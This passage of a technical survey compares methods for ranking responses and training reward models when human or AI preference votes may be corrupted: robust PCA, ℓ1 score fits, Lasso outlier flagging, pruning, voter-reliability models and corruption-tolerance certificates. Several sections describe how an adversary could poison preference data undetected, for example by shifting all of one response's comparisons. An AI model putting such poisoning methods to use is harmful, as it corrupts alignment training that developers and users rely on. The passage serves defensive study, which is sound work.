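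The inconsistencies were sometimes concentrated on a few items. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of US cities, 13.8% of the groups of three that included Denver violated the condition, versus 5.7% overall. Inconsistent judgments about one item can therefore resemble an attack on that item even when nobody has tampered with the comparisons.

Averaging over many prompts hides most of this. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 chatbots once they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all the instructions. Xing found a cyclic component in human votes from Chatbot Arena that was larger than sampling noise, but it seems to matter little for prediction. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model that allows cycles, with four parameters per chatbot, to 1.8 million Arena votes. Such flexible models improved the prediction of held-out votes by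 about 0.02% at most, and did worse than plain BTL scores on pairs missing from the training data.

Bakshi and colleagues found a consistent departure from the BTL model among related chatbots. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, whereas their results against other chatbots implied 60.3%. The gap is only 0.19 in log-odds, much less than the effect of reversing a comparison between clearly unequal responses. BTL scores are therefore a good approximation for ranking chatbots over many prompts. However, CURATRON has to clean tables for single prompts, which don't average over prompts.

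### Groups with different tastes

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that when groups of annotators follow different BTL models, their combined votes generally do not fit any single BTL model. The combined win rate for each pair is a weighted average of the groups' win rates, and averaging probabilities, unlike averaging log-odds, generally does not preserve the BTL form.

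For example, 60% of annotators might score responses A, B, C and D as 2, 1, 0 and 0. The other 40% might score them as 4, 8, 0 and 0, so they strongly prefer B to A.

| Comparison | Log-odds, larger group | Log-odds, smaller group | Combined win rate | Combined log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | −4 | 0.45 | −0.22 |
| A against C or D | 2 | 4 | 0.92 | 2.46 |
| B against C or D | 1 | 8 | 0.84 | 1.65 |
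| C against D | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

B wins 55% of the combined votes against A because the smaller group strongly prefers B. But A does better than B against C and D, and those results imply that A should lead B by 2.46 − 1.65 = 0.81. After a developer adds artificial responses, the repair with the smallest penalty is to treat A against B as corrupt and replace −0.22 with 0.81. In the cleaned table, 69% of annotators prefer A to B. Cleaning removes the minority's strong preference from the one comparison it decided, and Copeland ranking puts A first instead of B.

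Without artificial responses, robust PCA would not change the comparison, because C and D are tied and the matrix therefore has rank two whatever the value for A against B. Adding artificial responses helps to find false comparisons but, for the same reason, makes it easier to remove honest ones by mistake.

Real groups can be large enough for this to matter. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* fitted several orderings to human answers to the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. The largest component, with a weight of 59%, favoured saving children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favoured high-status people such as doctors and executives, and a third had the remaining 15%. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (2026) splits an aggregated preference matrix into two components with weights of 90%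 and 10% to illustrate how a single ranking can hide a minority's ordering.

### Reviewing the flags and fitting groups first

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method might mistake a minority for adversaries. They say it records every entry it corrects or filters, so a developer can review them, identify minority groups and take their preferences into account, for example by describing the group in the prompt during training. For data from several groups, they suggest separating the groups first and then cleaning each group's matrix. The separation would use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which group each observation came from and re-estimating each group's scores.

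Reviewing the flags would help in the example, since A against B would be on the list. A reviewer would still need to know who cast the votes, because the size of the correction doesn't distinguish a minority from an attacker. Review also misses any minority whose votes don't lead to flags. Suppose 90% of annotators follow the scores in the running example (2, 1, 0, −1 and −2) and 10% hold exactly the opposite scores. The combined table is the same as if everyone belonged to the majority and a random 10% of votes had been flipped. As in the earlier example of random flips, the table is almost exactly rank two, so robust PCA flags almost nothing and the minority never appears in the record.

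The same example limits the second reply. No procedure can determine from this table whether the dissenting votes came from a minority or from carelessness. The mixture model in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* lets each component make some choices at random, and one component that does so 20% of the time fits the table perfectly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more general result that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise votes. Stronger assumptions can help in large tables. In tests on synthetic data, the mixture model recovered up to four components well. With 15 responses or fewer, a developer would have much less data.

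One remedy is to pool many prompts. *MiCRo* (2025) fits a mixture of BTL models in which the weight of each group depends on the prompt. Another is to record which annotator cast each vote. Shirali and colleagues show that even a second vote from the same person makes it possible to improve DPO's objective, whereas no method can learn the average reward across groups from anonymous votes. With either remedy, coordinated attackers would look like one more group, and someone would have to judge whether that group is a legitimate minority whose votes should be kept.

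Mixed groups can also give a misleading ranking when there is nothing to remove. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups of users who rate summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average but wins 50.3% of the combined votes against each of the other two, so Copeland ranking puts it first. The matrix has rank two because there are only three responses, and robust PCA would leave it unchanged.

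### Bias that all the judges share

Suppose every judge favours longer answers, and the preference adds a fixed amount to each response's score:

| Response | Quality | Bonus for length | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The second-worst response now comes first. The observed log-odds are still differences between scores, so the singular values are 6.12, 6.12, 0, 0 and 0. A correct split therefore leaves S empty. Xing likewise notes that BTL scores can perfectly represent any systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers, even though that preference isn't what the developer wants to measure. An attacker who shifts all of a response's comparisons by the same amount escapes detection for the same reason. Artificial responses don't help, because the biased scores satisfy the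 BTL model too.

Cleaning can even preserve the length bias. If one careful group of annotators ignores length when comparing responses 1 and 4, the log-odds for that pair will be 3, while the rest of the table implies −0.5. Robust PCA should then flag the only unbiased comparison as corrupted and replace it with the biased value.

A developer can't correct for length within a single prompt's table, because each response has one length and any assumed effect of length can be offset by changing the scores. A leaderboard can correct for it because a chatbot's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt. Chatbot Arena's style control, which Bakshi and colleagues describe, adds length and formatting to the model of each vote.

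A bias that affects some comparisons more than others does disturb the sums, but correcting them may not improve the ranking. Xing gives an example in which annotators notice some differences in quality more easily than others. Responses A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. With one choice of scale, the observed log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C, and 2 for B over C. Every majority is correct, so the Copeland ranking is too, but a BTL fit puts B above A. If a developer adds artificial responses and applies robust PCA, the log-odds for A over B and B over C must sum to the log-odds for A over C. Changing any one of the three by 2 would satisfy this, but changing A over B from 0.4 to −1.6 would turn A's narrow win into a clear loss.

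### Choosing the rank

A developer who suspects cycles or mixed groups could run RORATRON with a rank of four, the next possible value after two. Veerathu and Rajkumar propose a model in which responses fall into blocks, with possible cycles inside each block and ordinary scores between blocks. With b blocks, a rank of at most 4b is enough to represent the winners, so three blocks need a rank of at most 12. Rajkumar and colleagues show that some patterns of winners among n responses need a rank that grows at least in proportion to √n.

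A higher rank leaves fewer comparisons to check the others against. A skew-symmetric matrix of rank r has r(2n − r − 1)/2 free values, which gives these figures for 15 responses and their 105 comparisons:

| Rank | Free values | Spare comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 78 |
| 4 | 50 | 55 |
| 6 | 69 | 36 |
| 14 | 105 | 0 |

For four or five responses, rank four already fits every possible table.

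Raising the rank to fit honest cycles weakens protection more than the number of spare comparisons suggests, because the higher rank can also fit the most obvious attack, which is to promote or demote a single response. As noted earlier, an adversary who corrupts only one response's comparisons can raise the rank of honest BTL log-odds to four at most. Robust PCA with r = 4 can therefore put everything into L and flag nothing, even if the adversary has reversed all of the best response's comparisons. With r = 6, the adversary can do the same to two responses.

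The singular values give a first indication of the rank. A developer can estimate how large they would be from sampling noise alone, then count the pairs that clearly exceed that level. In the four-response example, with very many votes, both pairs would exceed it, but the count can't show whether the second pair comes from a cycle or from corruption.

Prediction of held-back votes is another guide, but the result depends on which votes the developer holds back. Lee and Chen held back individual matches and chose the limit on the nuclear norm that best predicted them. If an adversary has reversed every vote on some pair, the held-back votes on that pair are reversed too, so a model flexible enough to reproduce the attack will predict them better. Holding back all the votes on a pair avoids this, because the model has to predict the pair from other comparisons. *Multiple latent orderings better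 predict language model preferences* uses this approach to compare one ordering with several. If the data may be corrupted, it also helps to compare median errors, so that a few false pairs don't determine the choice.

The safest way to choose the rank is to estimate it from a separate set of votes by trusted annotators on similar prompts. If those votes are close to rank two, a large extra pair of singular values in the crowd's votes may come from corrupted comparisons. If the trusted votes also need rank four, limiting the low-rank part to rank two would remove some of the preferences that the developer wanted to collect.

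## Other ways to rank or train on corrupted comparisons

Robust PCA uses little of what a developer usually knows about the data. It assumes only that the honest log-odds have low rank, although the BTL model specifies exactly which low-rank matrices are possible. It also works on averaged votes from one prompt, so it ignores who cast each vote and how people judged responses to other prompts. Several other methods use this information. Another approach leaves the votes unchanged and calculates how many corrupted votes a ranking could withstand.

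### Fitting scores by absolute error

Under the BTL model, the low-rank part must have the form s_i − s_j. A developer can therefore skip the search over rank-two matrices and choose the scores that minimise

Σ |M_ij − (s_i − s_j)|,

where M is the observed log-odds matrix and the sum counts each compared pair once. This is an ℓ1 fit, after the ℓ1 norm, which is a sum of absolute values. Least squares would square each error instead, and with a full table it gives the row averages that put response 2 first in the running example.

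The ℓ1 fit exactly recovers the true scores in the running example. The adversary changed response 1's log-odds against response 5 from 4 to −4, so the true scores have a total error of 8, all of it in that comparison. Suppose some other scores put response 1 ahead of response 5 by 4 + e.

1. Their error on the false comparison is at least 8 − |e|.
2. The honest log-odds on the route through response 2 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4. The new scores miss that total by |e|, so their errors on these two comparisons add up to at least |e|.
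3. The routes through responses 3 and 4 each add at least |e| too, because the three routes have no comparison in common.
4. The total error is therefore at least 8 + 2|e|. It can equal 8 only if e is zero and all the honest comparisons fit exactly, which leaves only the true scores (up to an added constant).

The earlier rank-two matrix with a total error of 7 doesn't contradict this, because its entries aren't differences of scores. With three responses, there is only one indirect route and the fit is no longer unique. *Statistical Ranking Using the ℓ1-Norm on Graphs*, by Osting, Darbon and Osher, gives a three-item example where some of the best fits put the whole inconsistency on one comparison and others spread it evenly over all three.

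The same reasoning works for any set of compared pairs. Suppose the developer starts from the true scores and raises those of one group of responses by a small amount. The error on each uncorrupted comparison between that group and the rest rises by that amount, while the error on each corrupted one falls by at most that amount. Any change of scores is a combination of such shifts, so the true scores are the only best fit if, however the responses are split into two groups, uncorrupted comparisons between the groups outnumber corrupted ones. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary for identifying the scores, so with exact log-odds the ℓ1 fit recovers the true scores whenever they are identifiable.

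For a full table of 15 responses, the condition allows any three corrupted comparisons per response. AltProj's theorem needs about 2,000 evenly spread responses to allow one corrupted comparison per response. The median of the two-step sums can handle as much corruption as the ℓ1 fit when every pair has votes, but the ℓ1 fit also works when some pairs have none.

With sampling noise, a similar count limits the error for a full table. If each response has at most d corrupted comparisons, the average error in the fitted score differences is at most

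2 / (1 − 4d/n)

times the average absolute noise in the honest entries. The factor is 2.7 for 15 responses with d = 1, and 10 with d = 3. The bound doesn't depend on incoherence, but it's still loose. With a hundred votes per pair and d = 1, it allows an average error of about 0.44 for the travel posts, whose scores typically differ by only 0.25. In practice most of the noise should average out. When there is no corruption and the noise is normally distributed, ℓ1 scores from a large table have standard errors only about 25% larger than least-squares scores.

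Osting and colleagues show that the ℓ1 fit is a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly, with 225 variables for 15 responses. They tested the method on jokes, films and tennis players. The ℓ1 and least-squares rankings disagreed on 0.23% of pairs for 128 jokes with 1.76 million ratings, and on 1.6% for 1,477 films. These datasets had no planted false comparisons, so the tests show that the two methods usually agree on ordinary data, but they don't show which is more accurate.

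They also counted how many comparisons each method fitted almost exactly. For 218 tennis players, the ℓ1 fit had 260 and least squares had none. This is weaker evidence of sparse errors than it seems, because with n players, some best ℓ1 fit always matches at least n − 1 comparisons exactly, which is 217 here.

### Flagging outliers with a Lasso penalty

Least squares handles sampling noise better than absolute errors do, and a developer can combine the two. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, start from HodgeRank, which fits scores by least squares and treats whatever the scores can't explain as cyclic inconsistency. They add a separate correction γ_ij for each comparison and minimise

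½ Σ (M_ij − (s_i − s_j) − γ_ij)² + λ Σ |γ_ij|.

The second term is a Lasso penalty, which sets most corrections to exactly zero. Any comparison with a non-zero correction counts as an outlier. Minimizing Huber's loss, which is quadratic for errors up to λ and linear beyond it, gives the same scores. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes the ℓ1 fit.

In the running example, the false comparison is the only one flagged for any λ below 4.8:

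| λ | Flagged | Score of response 1 | Score of response 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.8 | nothing | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 1 against 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 against 5 | 1.67 | −1.67 |
| Close to 0 | 1 against 5 | 2 | −2 |

Responses 2, 3 and 4 keep their true scores throughout, so any λ below 3 gives the correct ranking. The false comparison stands out because the least-squares fit is off by 4.8 on it and by at most 1.6 on every uncorrupted comparison. In the best rank-two fit, the false comparison had one of the smallest errors. Knowing that the low-rank part consists of score differences makes the false comparison detectable.

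The table also shows the method's bias: a flagged comparison still pulls the scores towards itself, in proportion to λ. Xu, Xiong and colleagues suggest dropping the flagged comparisons and refitting by least squares, which gives the exact scores here. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (2017) criticises the Lasso approach for the same bias and for the time it takes to repeat the calculation over many values of λ, though that time is negligible for 15 responses.

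The theoretical guarantee requires that no combination of corrupted comparisons match an honest one too closely. In a full table with at most one corrupted comparison per response, this condition holds when there are at least five responses. If the noise also has the same spread in every comparison and λ is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − 2/m, where m is the number of comparisons, the method flags no honest comparison. It also finds every corrupted comparison whose size exceeds a limit that depends on λ.

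To test detection, Xu, Xiong and colleagues simulated votes on 16 items and reversed a randomly chosen share of the votes. They entered each vote as +1 or −1, which avoids infinite log-odds. The results below show how often a randomly chosen reversed vote was flagged before a randomly chosen honest one, with 0.5 being chance level.

| Votes | 10% reversed | 30% reversed | 40% reversed | 45% reversed | 50% reversed |
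|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.903 | 0.782 | 0.503 |
| 5,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.984 | 0.933 | 0.501 |

A thousand votes is only about eight per pair, which is a realistic amount of data. But every honest vote in the simulation followed the true order, and the reversals were random. An adversary who reversed all the votes on a few chosen pairs would be harder to detect.

In a dataset of image-quality votes, seven of eleven raters preferred one version of an image to another, but the other version ranked higher after the method dropped the most suspicious 5% of comparisons. Xu, Xiong and colleagues then asked 20 more people to compare the two versions carefully in a laboratory, and 80% agreed with the revised ranking. One pair is weak evidence, but it shows how indirect comparisons can correct a misleading majority.

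### When generic robust PCA is preferable

Score fitting wrongly flags uncorrupted comparisons if the true preferences have low rank but don't follow the BTL model. For example, suppose response 1's comparisons are twice as decisive as the other responses', so its log-odds against responses 2 to 5 are 2, 4, 6 and 8 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table still has rank two, and a correct split by robust PCA leaves S empty. The ℓ1 fit ranks the responses correctly, but no score for response 1 can match more than one of its four comparisons, so the fit treats at least three uncorrupted results as errors.

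Robust PCA is therefore the better choice if a developer has evidence that some responses produce more decisive votes than others, or that the preferences follow a higher-rank model. It can also represent cycles, which scores can't. The ℓ1 fit works equally well on probits, so using Thurstone's model isn't a reason to prefer robust PCA.

Nguyen and colleagues add artificial bad responses before cleaning, which removes most of this advantage. Robust PCA then solves nearly the same problem as the ℓ1 fit, but on a larger matrix and with a less direct method.

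### Pruning inconsistent comparisons

Agarwal and colleagues also assume the BTL model, but their algorithm deletes suspicious comparisons before estimating scores. It relies on the fact that the log-odds of uncorrupted comparisons add up to zero around any cycle.

1. Find every short cycle whose log-odds add up to more than sampling noise could explain. At least one comparison in each such cycle must be corrupted.
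2. Give each comparison a suspicion level between 0 and 1. The levels in every inconsistent cycle must add up to at least 1, and the total for each item must stay below a small share of its number of comparisons. A linear programme finds the lowest total suspicion that satisfies these conditions.
3. Delete every comparison whose suspicion reaches a threshold, and estimate the scores from the rest with a standard spectral method.

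In the running example, every inconsistent cycle contains the comparison between responses 1 and 5. Without the limit per item, the lowest possible total is 1, which requires putting all the suspicion on that comparison. With the limit, the linear programme has no solution for a table this small.

For randomly chosen pairs, the theorem allows an adversary to corrupt a share of each item's comparisons of up to

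log(np) / (125 log n),

where p is the probability that a pair has been compared. This is 0.8% when every pair has votes, so the theorem covers one corrupted comparison per response only from 126 responses onwards. That is much better than AltProj's limit and doesn't depend on incoherence, but it's far below the quarter that an ℓ1 fit can handle when the log-odds are exact. The advantage of the pruning theorem is that it also covers sampling noise. With high probability, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to √(log n / K), the same rate as for data without corruption.

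However, the noise allowance is so large that, for the travel posts, the theorem's test for a cycle of three comparisons can't detect any inconsistency until each pair has about 660 votes.

The experiments suggest that the method works well beyond these limits. Agarwal and colleagues generated 50 items with about eight comparisons each and roughly 1,565 votes per comparison. The simulated adversary split the items in half and consistently shifted some of the comparisons between the halves, which is the hardest kind of attack to detect. As the corrupted share rose from 5% to 25%, the error of two standard methods grew steadily, while the pruning algorithm's error stayed flat until the share became too large. Tests on sushi preferences and Irish election data gave similar results. Neither standard method protects against corruption, so the experiments don't show whether pruning beats an ℓ1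 fit.

### Using the identity of the voters

All the methods so far start from a table of vote shares, which discards who voted for what. That information can reveal attacks that are undetectable from the table alone. Suppose 100 people vote on every pair in the running example, and 40 of them always vote for response 5, the worst. This changes all four of response 5's comparisons, so no uncorrupted comparison is left to show its true score. But an honest voter has only about a 1 in 37,000 chance of choosing response 5 in all four, so 40 voters who do so stand out.

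In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, Datar and Rajkumar (2022) study adversaries of this kind. Honest voters follow the BTL model, while malicious voters know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm, and can coordinate. They prove that Rank Centrality performs poorly even if only a small constant fraction of voters are malicious. Their own algorithm gives a reliable ranking when honest voters outnumber malicious ones. This guarantee limits the number of malicious voters, but not how many comparisons each can corrupt. Honest voters could easily lose their majority on a platform that lets one person open many accounts.

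Other methods address careless raters instead of malicious ones. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) looks for the ranking that agrees with as many votes as possible. The method allows raters to differ in accuracy without estimating their reliability or removing any of them. For pairwise votes, it needs only the vote totals for each pair.

The method's main assumption is that every rater is more likely to be right than wrong on every pair, which excludes raters who deliberately reverse their preferences. Under random sampling with enough votes per pair, the share of wrongly ordered pairs approaches zero as the number of raters grows. In simulations, Zhang and Chen found that the method substantially outperformed existing ones when raters' preferences varied widely, and remained competitive when the BTL model was correct.

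The method can still find the true ranking when a comparison is reversed, although the theory doesn't cover this case. In the running example, the true ranking contradicts only the false comparison, which has a net majority of 96% of the votes. Any ranking with response 5 above response 1 must contradict honest comparisons with net majorities totalling at least 169%. The true ranking is therefore the best one, with none of the ties that Copeland ranking produces. Finding the best ranking is NP-hard in general, but a computer can find it exactly for 15 responses.

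With AI judges, a developer usually knows which judge produced each result and can estimate how reliable that judge is. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) does this for ratings without human labels. The method alternates between estimating each item's quality from the ratings and estimating how strongly each judge's ratings depend on quality. A judge's weight is proportional to the square of that strength, so a judge that rates at random has almost no influence.

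Ahn proves that the method becomes more accurate than a plain average once there are enough items, and that it needs fewer items when the judges differ more in reliability. On three benchmarks, it correlated more closely with human ratings than any other score-averaging method tested. But it requires every judge's reliability to be positive, so it can ignore a judge who reverses good and bad but can't correct for the reversal. It also assumes that judges make independent errors, whereas language models often share biases.

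Two related papers adapt the idea to comparisons. *Who can we trust?* (2026) adds a reliability parameter for each judge to the BTL model. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that most extensions of BTL allow preferences to vary but still treat every comparison as equally reliable. Ahn also mentions CARE, which splits the matrix of judges' ratings into low-rank and sparse parts. CURATRON uses the same kind of split, but the rows of its matrix represent responses instead of judges.

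### Training losses for one label per pair

A reward model learns from all prompts at once, so it can detect suspicious labels even when each prompt has only one labelled pair. If thousands of other labels favour polite answers, one label that favours an insult stands out.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of sparse outliers to reward learning. Its method, R³M, adds a separate correction for each label to the difference between the two responses' rewards, and an ℓ1 penalty keeps most corrections at zero. If m is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's, the gradient of the ordinary training loss with respect to m has size 1 − g(m), where g(m) is the BTL probability that the chosen response wins. Solving for the correction shows that R³M caps this size at the penalty weight λ. With λ = 0.3,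 if the model currently scores the chosen response 4 below the rejected one, the gradient has size 0.3 instead of 0.98.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R³M learns the true rewards and identifies the outliers if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. The corrupted share must approach zero as the dataset grows, so the theorem doesn't cover a dataset in which a constant 10% of labels are wrong. They report that the method made reward learning more robust to several kinds of corruption in robot control and text generation, and that it works with DPO.

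FA-DPO, which Xu, Ye and colleagues propose in *When Human Preferences Flip*, uses the earlier formula for randomly flipped votes but gives each example its own flip probability f. The method estimates f from features of the example that are relevant to annotation, and alternates between updating these estimates and training the model. This suits mistakes with a recognisable cause, such as annotators misjudging certain kinds of answers. The method depends on the features because a single label gives little evidence about f, since a surprising label could come from a flip or from two almost equally good responses. An adversary could therefore choose to corrupt examples whose features make them look reliable.

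*RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each annotator instead. It alternates between two steps:

- For each label, calculate the probability that it's correct, based on the model's current preferences and the annotator's estimated reliability.
- Train the model with each label weighted by that probability, and the opposite label weighted by the remainder. Then set each annotator's reliability to the average probability of their labels.

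For example, suppose an annotator is right 90% of the time but chooses a response that the model gives only a 2% chance of winning. By Bayes' rule, the label is correct with probability 0.16, so the model trains mostly on the opposite label. This could reinforce the model's mistakes, because a model that initially favors the wrong response will treat correct labels as errors.

*RE-PO* proves that the procedure finds the annotators' true reliability if the model is perfectly calibrated and trains on the full dataset at each step. It also reports that adding the procedure to DPO and three similar methods generally improved them in experiments with Mistral and Llama 3 models, raising AlpacaEval 2 win rates by up to 7.0%. The developer must know who supplied each label to estimate each annotator's reliability.

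### Certifying a ranking without cleaning it

A developer can also leave the votes unchanged and ask how many would have to be false for a conclusion to be wrong. Khosravi and Huo call this number the corruption tolerance, and they certify that one option has had an advantage over another unless more than that many votes were corrupted. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, all the certificates for a pair are true at once, however often the platform updates them and however many votes the attacker corrupts.

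The calculation tracks the money of a hypothetical gambler who starts with one unit and bets on response i in every vote. With a bet size of 0.5, each win multiplies the money by 1.25 and each loss multiplies it by 0.75. If i had no real advantage and every vote were honest, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units.

Suppose i wins 73 of 100 votes. The gambler ends with about 5,000 units, 250 times the 20 needed. A forged win can multiply the money by at most 1.25, so 24 forged votes could account for a factor of at most 212, and the claim would still hold. Changing a loss to a win multiplies the money by 1.25 / 0.75 = 1.67, so the claim still holds with up to only 10 altered votes. Khosravi and Huo combine 14 bet sizes because large bets work best with few votes and small bets work best with many.

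They prove that the tolerance grows almost as fast as possible with the number of votes. If a response wins a fraction ½ + δ of its votes and there are no ties, each additional vote lets the claim withstand nearly 2δ more forged votes or δ more altered ones.

On Chatbot Arena, claims about clearly separated models withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes and half as many altered ones. The claim about the closest of the four pairs shown withstood about 200 forged votes. When Khosravi and Huo made claims about all pairs of models at once, they could not certify whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher.

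In the simulated attacks mentioned earlier, 400 forged votes for the slightly weaker of two models made standard confidence intervals wrong in every run, but made the certificates wrong in only about 1% of runs. When the attacker altered only 100 votes instead, the certificate designed for forged votes always failed, while the one designed for altered votes was wrong in about 1% of runs.

The main obstacle to certifying a ranking of responses to a single prompt is the small number of votes. Even five unanimous votes for a named response aren't enough at the 95% level if one may be corrupted, because four honest coin tosses would all favour that response one time in 16. The certificates also treat each pair separately, so they can't use indirect comparisons to show that a result is false. If an adversary has reversed all 100 votes on a pair, the certificate supports the wrong response, with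 a stated tolerance of fewer than 100 corrupted votes. This tolerance is correct, but it helps only a developer who can estimate how many votes an attacker might control.

### What each method needs and guarantees

The table summarises the conditions under which each method's guarantee applies. Several methods also worked outside those conditions in experiments.

| Method | Data needed | Corruption handled | Guarantee |
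|---|---|---|---|
| RORATRON | Many votes on every pair | A few comparisons per response, of any size | Small ranking error, but no corruption allowed with 1,024 responses or fewer |
| ℓ1 score fit | Many votes on enough pairs to connect all responses | A minority of the comparisons across every cut | Exact scores if the honest log-odds are exact |
| HodgeRank with a Lasso penalty | Votes on enough pairs to connect all responses | Sparse, large errors | Probably flags all the corrupted comparisons and no honest ones |
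| Pruning | Many votes on randomly chosen pairs | Up to 0.8% of each item's comparisons, or less if pairs are missing | Scores as accurate as without corruption, up to a constant factor |
| Byzantine Spectral Ranking | Votes with voter identities | Colluding voters | Reliable ranking if honest voters are in the majority |
| Maximum-score ranking | Vote totals for each pair | Careless raters who are still right more often than wrong | Share of wrongly ordered pairs approaches zero as raters are added |
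| AGORA | Ratings from several judges | Unreliable judges with independent errors | More accurate than a plain average with enough items |
| R³M | One label per pair, many prompts | Sparse flipped labels | Correct rewards if the corrupted share approaches zero |
| FA-DPO | One label per pair, with informative features | Flips that the features can predict | Assessed by experiment |
| RE-PO | One label per pair, with annotator identities | Annotators who differ in reliability | Correct reliabilities if the model is perfectly calibrated |
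| Corruption tolerance | Individual votes on each pair | Forged or altered votes, up to a stated number | With a chosen probability, the claim is true or more votes than that were corrupted |
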